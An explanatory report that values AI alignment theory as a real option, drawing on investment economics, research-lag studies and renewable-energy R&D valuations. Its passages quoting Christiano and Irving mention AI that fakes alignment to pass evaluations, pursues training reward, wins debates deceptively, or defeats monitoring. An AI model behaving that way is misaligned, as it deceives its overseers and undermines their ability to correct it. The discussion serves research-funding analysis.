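# Real-options valuation of alignment theory under uncertain AI timelines

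## Alignment theory as an option on a solution that may be needed

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Most work on it is empirical, meaning researchers test existing models, change how they train them and observe the results. Alignment theory is the smaller, mathematical and conceptual branch that seeks methods that would still work for systems far more capable than today's. Its results can take years to mature, and developers may never need them.

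In economics, a real option is the right, without the obligation, to take some later action, such as building a factory or dropping a project. Spending on alignment theory can buy such a right. If the research succeeds and developers turn out to need the results, they can use them, but they are not committed to doing so. The more familiar measure, net present value (NPV), is the expected benefits of a plan fixed in advance minus its expected costs, both discounted to today. Real-options valuation and NPV can lead to different conclusions about whether a research programme is worth funding. Searches found no published valuation of alignment theory as a real option, so this report takes its method from the economics of investment.

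### What theorists are trying to make

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so. Researchers ordinarily learn how a network behaves by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is a poor guide to a disaster that happens once in a billion runs, so ARC wants to calculate the answer from the network's weights, which are its learned numerical parameters.

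*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that beats sampling in one simple case, multilayer perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network) with random weights. The method passes a statistical summary of the inputs (means, covariances and higher-order terms called cumulants) through the network layer by layer. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², the paper's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width, while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a small enough ε. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated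 became rarer, which matters for estimating the probability of catastrophes.

But a random network has learned nothing, and ARC worries about learned behaviour. Michael Winer, a co-author of the paper, sets out the rest of the plan in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself. Researchers would record structure as it forms during a model's training, use that record to sharpen their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Winer admits that, for recording structure, ARC lacks "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC has also spent little time on messy real-world inputs. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model *to*, and tests of any answer are years away.

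In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who returned to run ARC that year, describes its plan as resting on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 percent overall chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

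Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts further from present-day networks. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes the goal as a mathematical theory of agents from which one could prove that an alignment protocol works, given clearly stated assumptions. Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), presents a candidate protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, as a hypothesised way for an AI to learn its user's values reliably and act on them.

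Much of the groundwork concerns a gap in learning theory. Standard guarantees assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the learner already entertains. That assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner, and an AI living among people and other AIs is in exactly that position. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a weaker assumption in a simple setting. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses an action in each of T rounds and sees what comes of it. In the robust version each hypothesis describes the environment only partly, and an adversary fills in the rest. The learner's regret is

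R = T·V* − E[total reward],

where V* is the average reward per round that someone who knew the right hypothesis could guarantee against the worst adversary. Kosoy and Pathak found a linear special case in which an algorithm runs in polynomial time and keeps regret to roughly √T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. They also proved that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for them exists unless P = NP. They call the work "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment may require, which seems right: between this result and a protocol that a developer could run lie most of the theory and all of the engineering.

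The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has funded a broader range of theory. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications, and the winners work in fields from learning theory to economics. Some of the projects are largely experimental. The round paid out over £27 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the programme has since closed to applications, and the institute does not expect to run a similar one in 2026.

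One goal of AISI's alignment team has been an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour as training time, data and similar resources grow. In AISI's research agenda, such a proof is one part of a safety case, alongside tests of real models. The leading example is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge decides, under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. Some of the open problems are narrow. For example, AISI invited researchers to remove a single factor from the bound on the size of the computation that one component of a debate protocol must perform, or to prove that this is impossible.

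Others are broad. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, described one in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In experiments at OpenAI, human debaters argued over physics problems before a judge who had not seen the material. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the flaw in it. The honest debater could only insist that a flaw existed somewhere. Theorists can model this failure mathematically, but they have no good fix. Irving also said that "currently you absolutely cannot" prove, even in a toy setting, that such oversight would work on a superintelligent system.

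In June 2026, Irving and others from AISI's alignment team founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a branch of learning theory to neural networks. Resolution said in its founding announcement that no existing theory non-profit had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. Nothing in the three programmes contradicts this harsh judgement of the founders' own field.

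### From a stock option to a research budget

A call option on a stock gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the exercise price, until some expiry date. If the share rises above that price, the holder buys and gains. Otherwise, the holder does nothing and loses only what the option cost.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) showed that a firm's opportunity to invest has the same form. In its example, a widget factory costs $800, takes no time to build and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now has an NPV of −800 + 1,100 = $300, while the opportunity to wait a year and build only if the price rises is worth $386 today. The extra $86 is the value of being able to decide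 against building if the price falls, which the firm gives up if it builds now.

Firms come by such opportunities in various ways, and Pindyck includes patents and technological knowledge among them. Alignment research fits that description fairly closely.

| Call option on a stock | Widget factory | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid for the option | Whatever the firm spent to get the opportunity | Research budget |
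| The share | The factory | A usable solution |
| Exercise price | $800 to build | Cost of adopting the solution |
| Exercise | Building | Developers adopt the solution |
| Expiry date | The date a patent lapses, say | Arrival: the date when AI becomes powerful enough to require a solution |

The exercise price deserves more attention than it usually gets, because developers must do further work to put a theorem into practice. Irving told 80,000 Hours that if Resolution's work goes very well, it will be able to show developers that one algorithm overcomes a known obstacle and another does not. The developers would then have to scale the algorithm up, reproduce it on their own systems and tune it. The method might also make the resulting model slower or less capable.

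The analogy with a stock option is imperfect. Someone who pays for a stock option is certain to get it, while a research budget buys only a chance of a solution. A stock option also has a fixed expiry date, but nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. A member of Resolution's agent foundations team, which studies what it is to be a rational agent, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

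Funders can also pay for the research in instalments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Coefficient Giving has therefore kept an option on the second sum. Kosoy applied for funding on a much smaller scale, to add a third researcher to a group of two that had spent about $400,000 in a year.

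The formulas that traders use, such as Black–Scholes, cannot be applied to these quantities because they depend on a hedge that is not possible with alignment theory. The widget factory shows how the hedge works. Suppose the owner of the opportunity also sells 8.5 widgets short, which means borrowing them, selling them at today's price and owing them back next year. If the price goes to $150, the opportunity is worth $850 and the debt is $1,275. If it goes to $50, the opportunity is worthless and the debt is $425. Either way, the opportunity is worth $425 less than the debt. Because the outcome is the same, the position carries no risk and must earn the risk-free rate of interest. That condition, together with the fee for borrowing widgets, fixes the value of the opportunity at $386.

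All of this requires a market in widgets, or in something whose price moves with theirs. Nobody trades solutions to alignment. Shares in AI companies are no substitute, because their prices follow expected profits, which could rise or fall as developers become more likely to need a solution. There is also no price history from which to estimate the volatility that Black–Scholes requires.

For cases like this, Pindyck falls back on the simpler method of calculating the NPV of each possible strategy and choosing the highest. This means drawing a decision tree, with a probability on each branch and a choice wherever someone can make one. For the factory, this again gives $386, because investors can diversify away the risk in widget prices. They cannot diversify away the loss of human control over AI, so anyone who values alignment theory by plain expected values is choosing to treat a small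 chance of a huge loss as just as bad as a certain loss of the same average size, and has no market price to correct the probabilities if they are wrong.

Real option value is the extra value of being able to decide later, compared with committing today to the best fixed plan. Quasi-option value, a term from environmental economics, is the narrower gain from information that arrives while one delays an irreversible step.

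### Why developers might not need it

Alignment theory can be treated as an option because it may not be needed if cheaper methods are enough. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving describes the leading companies' approach as a mixture of training models to have a good character, using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and watching closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but complains that nobody has a strong argument that it will carry over from models at or below human level, where all the evidence comes from, to models well above it.

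Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. Around 2022, a team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racism, which it did fairly well. When the team then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Tom Reed, the interviewer, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that better models generalise better. Irving agreed that they probably do, but said today's best models still make plenty of such mistakes. One anecdote about an old model is limited evidence, but it shows how a method can pass every test its designers thought of and still fail in a new domain.

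Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He reasons that the methods are likely to fail together. Attempts to shape how models generalise could all fail if capable models come to pursue whatever training rewards, however developers set the training up. Monitoring could fail everywhere once people can no longer recognise a harmful action even when someone points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem but not fix it. Christiano therefore calls ARC's approach a "backup plan", which is close to calling it an option.

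That 20 to 30 percent is the probability that existing methods break down, not the probability of disaster. If they do break down, the world might find another approach in time. In the remaining cases, existing methods could work in principle, but Christiano still sees a good chance that developers apply them badly, and new theory would do little to prevent that.

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its present level, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. A 10 percent chance of removing the whole risk would lower it from 20 percent to 18 percent, so his estimate already includes a heavy discount for partial success and for what others would have done anyway. It doesn't include the cost of adoption, which the option view can account for.

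### An illustration

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Research costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5. Developers turn out to need the result with probability 0.3, whether or not the research succeeds. Adopting it costs 8 and brings a benefit of 20 if they need it and nothing otherwise.

Suppose first that everyone commits in advance to adopting whatever the research produces. A successful result then has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 − 8 = −2, because developers pay the 8 every time and collect the 20 less than a third of the time. The whole plan is worth

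0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 8) − 1 = −2.

Now let them wait and adopt only if they find that they need it. Success and need coincide with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the net gain in that case is 20 − 8 = 12, so the plan is worth

0.15 × 12 − 1 = +0.8.

| What happens | Probability | Committed to adopting | Adopting only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fails | 0.50 | −1 | −1 |
| Succeeds, and developers need it | 0.15 | +11 | +11 |
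| Succeeds, and they do not | 0.35 | −9 | −1 |
| **Expected value** | | **−2.0** | **+0.8** |

The plans differ only in the third row. Flexibility saves an adoption cost of 8 in 35 percent of cases, which accounts for the whole gap of 2.8. A funder who would otherwise have rejected the project and ended with 0 gains 0.8 from the flexible plan. Research can still be worth its cost despite an 85 percent chance that nobody uses the results, provided that adoption is expensive and people can decline it.

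That result depends heavily on two assumptions, both doubtful for alignment. The first is that the research's chance of success is independent of whether developers need it. If alignment is a hard problem, simpler methods and theoretical research will tend to fail in the same worlds. If the overall chance of success stays at 0.5 but is only 0.2 in the worlds where developers need the result (and about 0.63 in the others), the flexible plan is worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 12 − 1 = −0.28. The plan's value depends on the chance of success given that simpler methods have failed, so a funder who considers only the overall chance will overvalue the research.

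The second assumption is that developers find out whether they need the solution before they have to decide on it. Christiano gives a reason to doubt this: an AI that wanted above all to be deployed widely would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Suppose the warning signs appear in 80 percent of the cases where developers need the solution, and also, falsely, in 20 percent of the cases where they do not. If developers adopt whenever they see a warning, the plan is worth

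0.5 × (0.3 × 0.8 × 12 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 8) − 1 = −0.12.

A fairly good alarm is not quite good enough at these prices. With no alarm, developers would do best never to adopt, and the funder would lose the research budget. Part of the value of alignment theory therefore depends on empirical work, because developers would learn that they need the theory by testing real models.

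## How slow-maturing basic science is valued when it has no deadline

Like alignment theory, much of basic science may take decades to prove useful, and governments fund it anyway. Economists have measured how long the wait tends to be, and a few have valued public research as an option. Their methods suit research whose results still work if they come late. A theory of alignment might not work if it came after powerful AI, so ordinary science provides a baseline for the value of slow research when lateness only delays the benefits.

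### How long the wait is

The best-known measurement is in *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991), which surveyed 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. Research executives estimated that, without academic research from the previous 15 years, their firms could not have developed about 11 percent of the products and 9 percent of the processes without a delay of a year or more. For these innovations, the average time from the academic finding to the first commercial use was seven years.

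| Industry | Share of new products that depended on recent academic research | Average lag (years), products and processes |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 27% | 8.8 |
| Instruments | 16% | 4.2 |
| Metals | 13% | 9.8 |
| Information processing | 11% | 7.0 |
| Electrical equipment | 6% | 5.3 |
| Chemicals | 4% | 6.8 |
| Oil | 1% | no reliable data |

Mansfield's seven-year lag is probably too short for basic science. If an innovation needed several academic findings, he measured the lag from the last one, and his 15-year limit excluded the slowest cases. Webre's 1993 memorandum for the US Congressional Budget Office, *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, adds that the academics whom firms later named as most useful worked mainly in applied fields such as engineering and computer science. Few advocates of the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the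 government was then funding, expected it to have any commercial effect within 15 years.

Still, the cutoff may matter less than it seems. Mansfield cites an older data set, covering 1953 to 1973 with no such limit, in which the average lag was 7.2 years. The lag had shortened significantly by 1986–94, according to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, a summary of Mansfield's follow-up survey.

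Studies of agriculture suggest longer lags. *Research Lags Revisited*, which draws on evidence from US agriculture, argues that many researchers underestimate the time between the first spending on research and its eventual economic effects. The lags differ partly because Mansfield measured the time to first commercial use, whereas a new crop variety raises national productivity only as farmers across the country adopt it. First use is the more relevant measure for alignment theory, because a handful of companies build the most advanced models. But alignment theory is further from application than most of the research Mansfield's firms used.

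### What a late result loses

To compare benefits at different dates, economists discount them. A benefit B that comes t years from now is worth

B / (1 + r)^t

today, where r is the annual discount rate. At 3 percent, a benefit 20 years away keeps about 55 percent of its value. At 7 percent it keeps 26 percent, and at 20 percent, as Mansfield points out, a dollar shrinks to about 3 cents. So the case for slow research depends at least as much on the discount rate as on the lag.

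Mansfield also estimated the return on academic research, by finding the interest rate i that solves

X × [1/(1 + i)^7 + 1/(1 + i)^8 + … + 1/(1 + i)^14] = C.

Here C is a year's worldwide spending on academic research, and X is the yearly benefit from the innovations that follow. The benefits begin after seven years and last for only eight, because Mansfield assumed that without the academics somebody else would have made the same innovations possible eight years later. (The firms thought it would have taken at least nine.) The spending is therefore credited only with making the innovations possible sooner. Mansfield estimated a return of 28 percent a year, or 10 percent if one ignores everything that users gain from new products. Webre's main objection is that this is an average over all academic research, and the return on an extra dollar could be higher or lower.

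By the same equation, the research would remain an excellent investment even if its benefits came much later. If equally large benefits began 13 years later, in year 20, the return would fall from 28 to about 11 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, each dollar of research would bring benefits worth $5.70 instead of $8.40, a loss of about a third.

This also limits what speed is worth. Metcalfe and Georghiou (2026) describe a trade-off between time and cost in *Science Policy*, an essay they wrote in 1985 for a British advisory board. More money brings a given advance sooner, but with diminishing returns. At a 3 percent discount rate, bringing a result forward from year 20 to year 10 raises its value from 55 to 74 percent of what it would be worth if it arrived today. With no deadline, a funder should therefore pay no more than 19 percent of that undelayed value to save the ten years,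 and rushing is seldom justified.

### Why long life and many uses help

Because people can decline to use a research result, uncertainty about its worth can raise the value of the option to use it. Suppose two results each cost 10 to put into practice (the numbers are invented). The first will be worth either 8 or 12, with equal probability, and the second either 0 or 20. Both are worth 10 on average, so committing in advance to use either one has a net value of zero. If people can decide after learning what a result is worth, the option to use the first is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the option to use the second is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

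Basic science seems to produce results that vary more in value. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science are more likely to have either very high or very low value. But this variance helps only if it doesn't lower the average value and people can tell good results from bad ones before they pay to use them.

A long life helps because a use may take a long time to turn up. Let h be the hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that someone finds a use, given that nobody has found one yet. If the use will be worth V when it appears and the result never goes out of date, its expected value today is

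V × h / (h + r).

With h at 2 percent and r at 3 percent, that is 0.40V. If the result became obsolete after ten years, it would be worth only 0.16V. If five separate fields might each find the use, so that h is 10 percent, the value rises to 0.77V. Even if that research took 20 years to finish, it would be worth 0.42V, slightly more than a finished result with a single possible field of use.

Alignment theory has some of this breadth. Better methods for estimating rare events in neural networks, which ARC is working on, would presumably interest engineers who aren't concerned about AI takeover. However, the main reason for funding alignment theory is one use in one situation.

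It also matters who can exercise the option. Metcalfe and Georghiou point out that nobody can enforce property rights in fundamental knowledge, so anyone may use it. They saw this as a problem for Britain, which might pay for discoveries that other countries exploit. A funder who wants AI to be safe wherever it is built does not have this problem, but without property rights, private investors have little reason to share the cost.

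### Valuing public research as an option

Vonortas and Desai (2007), in *'Real options' framework to assess public research investments*, propose treating an R&D strategy as a chain of real options, in which funding each stage buys the right to fund the next. They argue that the method can in principle cover long-term basic research as well as product development, and that it would join research planning and budgeting, which public bodies tend to do separately.

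A chain of grants can be worth much more when the funder can decide on each grant after seeing the result of the one before. Suppose, again with invented numbers and no discounting, that a first grant costs 1 and has a 30 percent chance of showing promise. A second grant would cost 5 and have a 50 percent chance of producing a result worth 40 if the first had shown promise, and no chance otherwise. After a promising start, the second grant is worth 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15, so the first is worth 0.3 × 15 − 1 = 3.5. A funder who had to commit to both grants at the start would expect to gain nothing, since 0.15 × 40 − 6 = 0.

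#### Vaccines

Hsu and Schwartz (2003), in *A Model of R&D Valuation and the Design of Research Incentives*, apply a real-options model to vaccines for diseases of poor countries, which drug companies have too little reason to develop. The value of a vaccine project depends on the quality of the vaccine, the time and cost of completing it, and the demand for it, all of which are uncertain. They use the model to compare ways a charity or an international body could encourage the research, judging each by its cost to the sponsor, the chance of success, the benefit to consumers and the cost per person successfully vaccinated.

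Promises to buy the finished vaccine generally did better than subsidies for research costs, and longer patents had no effect. The best scheme on all four measures combined a purchase commitment with a co-payment by the sponsor. A promise to buy raises the value of exercising the option, whereas a subsidy makes the option cheaper to acquire. A purchase commitment would be hard to copy for alignment theory because, while a sponsor can say in advance what a malaria vaccine has to do, nobody can yet specify what a solution to alignment must do. A contract that paid for a poor substitute could also do harm.

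#### Renewable energy

The valuations closest to alignment theory concern research on renewable electricity. The US government began funding it in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, as a backup in case fossil fuels became expensive.

Davis and Owens (2003), in *Optimizing the Level of Renewable Electric R&D Expenditures Using Real Options Analysis*, valued the right to deploy renewables whenever they become cheap enough. The asset is the money consumers would save. Wind power then cost about 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and electricity from gas about 3.5 cents. In the model, research costing $300 million a year lowers the cost of renewables by 1 percent a year, while fossil costs rise by 0.3 percent a year. Both costs move randomly around these trends, with an annual volatility of 11 percent for fossil costs. The option is "virtually perpetual" because the technology has a long shelf life.

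Davis and Owens found that deploying renewables at once would be worth −$35.3 billion. Committing to deploy them on the best fixed date, 22.7 years later, would be worth $4.8 billion, even at a discount rate of 7 percent. If the government could instead watch prices and choose when to deploy, the value would rise to $30.6 billion. The $25.8 billion gain over the best fixed plan is the real option value. Davis and Owens attribute about 40 percent of the full $66 billion improvement over immediate deployment to better timing and 60 percent to insurance against high fuel prices, but their figures give 61 percent for timing and 39 percent for insurance.

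Most of the $30.6 billion was the value of technology that already existed. When Davis and Owens set the research budget to zero, that technology was still worth $26.3 billion, so further research added $4.3 billion. The $4.3 billion is the relevant figure for a funder setting next year's budget. Anyone valuing alignment theory could similarly overstate the value of a new grant by including the value of everything the field has already learned.

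Davis and Owens also calculated that the government should quadruple its spending, to $1.2 billion a year. That figure follows from the model's assumption that each extra dollar lowers costs at the same rate until the decline reaches 4 percent a year, which happens at roughly $1.2 billion. Davis and Owens acknowledge this and say the exercise is valuable for its insights, not its recommended budget. Metcalfe and Georghiou had similarly argued that an investment framework for science spending in general should help people ask consistent questions, and that people should not expect precise answers from it.

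Siddiqui, Marnay and Wiser (2005), in *Real Options Valuation of US Federal Renewable Energy Research*, wanted a method that government officials could follow. They used a binomial lattice, a decision tree in which the cost of fossil electricity either rises or falls by a fixed proportion each year. At every point, the government can abandon the research, deploy the technology or pay for another year of work. With the cost of deployment itself set to zero, as in their example, the value V at each point is the largest of three quantities:

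- −A, where A is the cost of abandoning the research;
- W, the expected savings from deploying now;
- −R + β × [p × V(up) + (1 − p) × V(down)], where R is a year's research budget, β discounts by one year, and p is the probability that fossil costs rise.

Working backwards from the final year gives the value today. Siddiqui and colleagues assumed that a budget of $250 million a year for 20 years would lower the cost of renewables from 6 to 5 cents. Fossil electricity started at 4.5 cents, and the price of fossil fuel was the only uncertainty.

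With volatilities of 3, 6, 12 and 20 percent a year, the option was worth $36 billion, $46 billion, $70 billion and $104 billion. The value rises with volatility, as option theory predicts, but Siddiqui and colleagues thought the amounts looked "suspiciously high". They attributed this to the totals including existing technology as well as the results of new research. That can't be the full explanation, because when they repeated the exercise with no uncertainty, existing technology was worth only $1.4 billion. Future research was worth −$2.5 billion and the freedom to abandon it $0.85 billion, so the total was roughly zero. A volatility of 3 percent seems too small to raise that total to $36 billion, so the upward pattern is more trustworthy than the amounts.

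They also ignored the risk that the research would fail, which is a far more serious omission for alignment theory than for wind turbines. They thought the real reason for funding renewables was the fear of a sudden change, such as limits on carbon emissions, and doubted that random drift in fuel prices captured it. Christiano's worry that existing alignment methods will fail together is also a fear of sudden change. Energy economists could look for such changes in 30 years of gas prices, but alignment researchers have no comparable record.

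### Whether funders behave as the theory predicts

If experienced investors in research already acted like option holders, that would be some evidence that real-options valuation fits the problem, though the method could be sound even if nobody used it.

McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, looked for real-options reasoning in the patents of 31 large pharmaceutical firms from 1979 to 1995. A first patent in a new technical area might be luck, so they treated a second as the deliberate purchase of an option. The firms took out 7,654 first patents and followed 4,013 of them with a second in the same area. McGrath and Nerkar used a Cox model, a standard way of estimating how various factors raise or lower a hazard rate, which here is the rate at which firms took out second patents.

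They expected firms to prefer areas of wide scope, because returns there should vary more. They expected firms that had already entered many new areas to be slower to enter another, since they had older options to attend to. They also expected competitors to encourage investment by signalling that an area was promising and adding to shared knowledge about it. All three predictions held. The effect of competition weakened in crowded areas and would have reversed at about 152 competitors, far above the average of 37.

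The sizes of the effects support the theory less well. McGrath and Nerkar's coefficients imply that an increase of one standard deviation in either measure of scope raised the rate of second patents by about 5 percent. The same increase in either measure of competition raised the rate by 16 to 21 percent, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of areas already entered lowered it by 22 percent. Option theory's most distinctive prediction is that firms favor variance, but scope, which stands in for variance here, had the weakest effect. That effect is also ambiguous, because a patent with many claims may promise a higher average return as well as a more variable one. The other two effects could occur without option reasoning, since firms with limited budgets would hesitate to open new areas and firms that simply copied one another would follow competitors.

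Drug companies also own what they discover and can sell it. The record of public funders is less encouraging. Siddiqui and colleagues describe how the US Department of Energy estimated the benefits of its renewable-energy research by comparing a forecast in which the programme met its goals with one in which it did not exist. The National Research Council had recommended in 2001 that the benefits of keeping options open be counted separately, but Siddiqui and colleagues thought the department unlikely to adopt a complicated options model quickly.

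The department's budget followed the oil price. Davis and Owens report that the budget rose to $1.56 billion in 1980, after the Iranian Revolution, and that the government cut it by nearly 90 percent over the next decade. Some reduction made sense, since cheap oil lowers the value of an alternative. But a cut that deep suggests that the government funded renewables when it expected to need them soon, and gave little weight to the chance of needing them later.

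## Learning how hard the problem is by working on it

US officials could watch the oil price to learn what cheap renewable power would be worth, but somebody had to do the research to learn how hard it would be to develop. Similarly, nobody knows how much work it would take to turn today's theorems in alignment theory into a method that developers could use, and the most direct way to find out is to try.

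Economists use the term "technical uncertainty" for uncertainty about a project's difficulty that only working on the project can resolve. The less a funder knows about the difficulty, the more willing they should be to start, provided they can stop later.

### A project of unknown cost

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, working paper 1992, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 1993) gives the example of a project whose first phase costs 1. There is a 50% chance that this phase completes the project and a 50% chance that a second phase, costing 4, is needed. The finished project pays 2.8. The expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the NPV is −0.2, and a funder who had to commit to the whole project would refuse.

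A funder who can stop will never buy the second phase, since it costs 4 and brings in only 2.8. For that funder the project is worth

−1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.4.

The right to stop adds 0.6, because it avoids a loss of 1.2 half the time. It has value only because the results of the first phase can change what the funder does next. If the second phase cost 2, the funder would pay for it whenever the project needed it, and the right to stop would be worth nothing.

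In the full model, the news arrives continuously. Let K be the expected cost of finishing the project from where it now stands, I the rate of spending (up to some maximum), and V the payoff on completion, which the funder knows in advance. With technical uncertainty alone, K changes according to

dK = −I dt + β√(IK) dz.

The first term represents progress, with each dollar spent lowering the expected remaining cost by a dollar. The second represents surprises, where dz is a random shock that averages zero and β sets how large the shocks are. If spending stops, both terms become zero and K stays constant, because nobody learns anything about an idle project. The shocks also shrink as K falls, since there is little left to learn about a nearly finished project.

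The best policy is to spend at the maximum rate while K is below a threshold K*, and to stop for good if K rises above it. When the interest rate is zero,

K* = (1 + ½β²)V.

Without uncertainty, this becomes the ordinary rule of investing when the cost is less than the payoff. When β = 1, the standard deviation of the total cost equals its expected value, and the funder should continue until the expected remaining cost is 50 percent above the payoff. Pindyck considered standard deviations of 25 to 50 percent unremarkable for large projects and thought β could easily exceed 1 in R&D.

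A positive interest rate lowers the thresholds because the payoff comes late. Pindyck's figures below are for a payoff of 10, maximum spending of 2 a year and an interest rate of 5 percent.

| β | Standard deviation of total cost | Threshold K* | Value of the opportunity when K = 8.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.93 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 10.16 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 100% | 13.77 | 1.60 |

To see why the threshold rises, let F(K) be the value of the opportunity to carry on. The funder should spend as long as

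−F′(K) + ½β²K·F″(K) ≥ 1.

The 1 is the dollar spent. The first term is the value of the progress it buys, and the second is the value of the information. Because the funder can quit, good luck raises F by more than equally bad luck lowers it, which makes the information term positive.

Suppose that V is 10, β is 1 and the interest rate is zero, so the threshold is 15. A project with an expected remaining cost, K, of 12 is then worth 0.56 if the funder can abandon it, but would lose 2 on average if the funder committed to finishing it. Early spending mainly helps the funder find out whether to continue. A dollar spent when K is 12 buys 36 cents' worth of progress and 64 cents' worth of information. By the time K has fallen to 5, a dollar buys 89 cents' worth of progress and 11 cents' worth of information.

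Even at β² = 2, where the standard deviation of the total cost becomes infinite, the zero-interest threshold is only twice the payoff, so a funder could not use this argument to defend research whose expected cost is ten times its expected benefit. But this limit assumes that surprises come steadily throughout the project. Pindyck notes that the threshold could be much higher if much of the uncertainty disappears early on.

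He also models input-cost uncertainty, or uncertainty about the price of research effort. This has the opposite effect because prices change whether or not anyone invests, so it can be worth waiting to see how they move.

### Learning about the benefits

Pindyck credits an earlier paper, Roberts and Weitzman's *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981), with the idea that a funder should sometimes begin a project with a negative NPV. In their model, the funder learns mainly about the project's benefits rather than its cost. The funder pays for one stage at a time, can quit after any stage, and receives nothing until the last is complete.

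Let C be the expected remaining cost, μ the current estimate of the benefit and σ the standard deviation of that estimate. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and that σ shrinks in proportion to C. They prove that the funder should then continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In words, one takes a bell curve centred on zero, keeps only the part above μ, and compares its average with the remaining cost.

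If σ equals C, this means continuing while the expected benefit is more than about 30 percent of the remaining cost. Once σ exceeds about 1.25 times C, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is zero, because the funder will collect only if the benefit turns out to be positive. Similarly, a cheap seismic test can be worth buying on an oil field that will probably lose money, because the driller builds the rig only if the test is encouraging.

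The assumption that σ shrinks in step with C is a compromise. One economist had suggested that uncertainty falls faster than remaining costs, and another that it often falls more slowly. Roberts and Weitzman remark on how little anyone knew about this, and nobody seems to know how the two are related in alignment theory either.

Some evidence from company spending fits the theory. Firms cut investment in equipment and structures sharply in recessions, when uncertainty is high, but they cut R&D much less. In *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, Crouzet and Eberly (2026) argue that this could be because uncertainty encourages research but delays other investment. In quarterly data for the US private sector, the correlation with the business cycle is 0.73 for equipment and structures and 0.45 for R&D (*Supplemental appendix to "R&D Uncertainty and Cycles"*, 2026).

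Their model combines the two kinds of cost uncertainty in one equation. With only technical uncertainty and a zero interest rate, it has the same threshold as Pindyck's, so a rise in uncertainty lifts the threshold and a firm restarts some of its paused projects. The correlations are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it, since firms might keep their researchers through a recession because they would be hard to replace.

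### When the news arrives

For a funder of alignment theory, a lot depends on how soon the research reveals its difficulty. Suppose a programme costs 10 in total and has a 30 percent chance of producing something worth 30, and otherwise produces nothing (the numbers are invented, and there is no discounting). Committing to the whole programme is worth 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1. If the funder learns the outcome after spending an amount s, and stops if it is bad, the programme is worth

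−s + 0.3 × (30 − (10 − s)) = 6 − 0.7s.

| Spent before the funder learns the outcome | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | −0.3 |
| 10 (no chance to stop) | −1.0 |

The chance of success is the same in every row, but one research agenda can still be worth much more than another if, should it fail, it would fail sooner.

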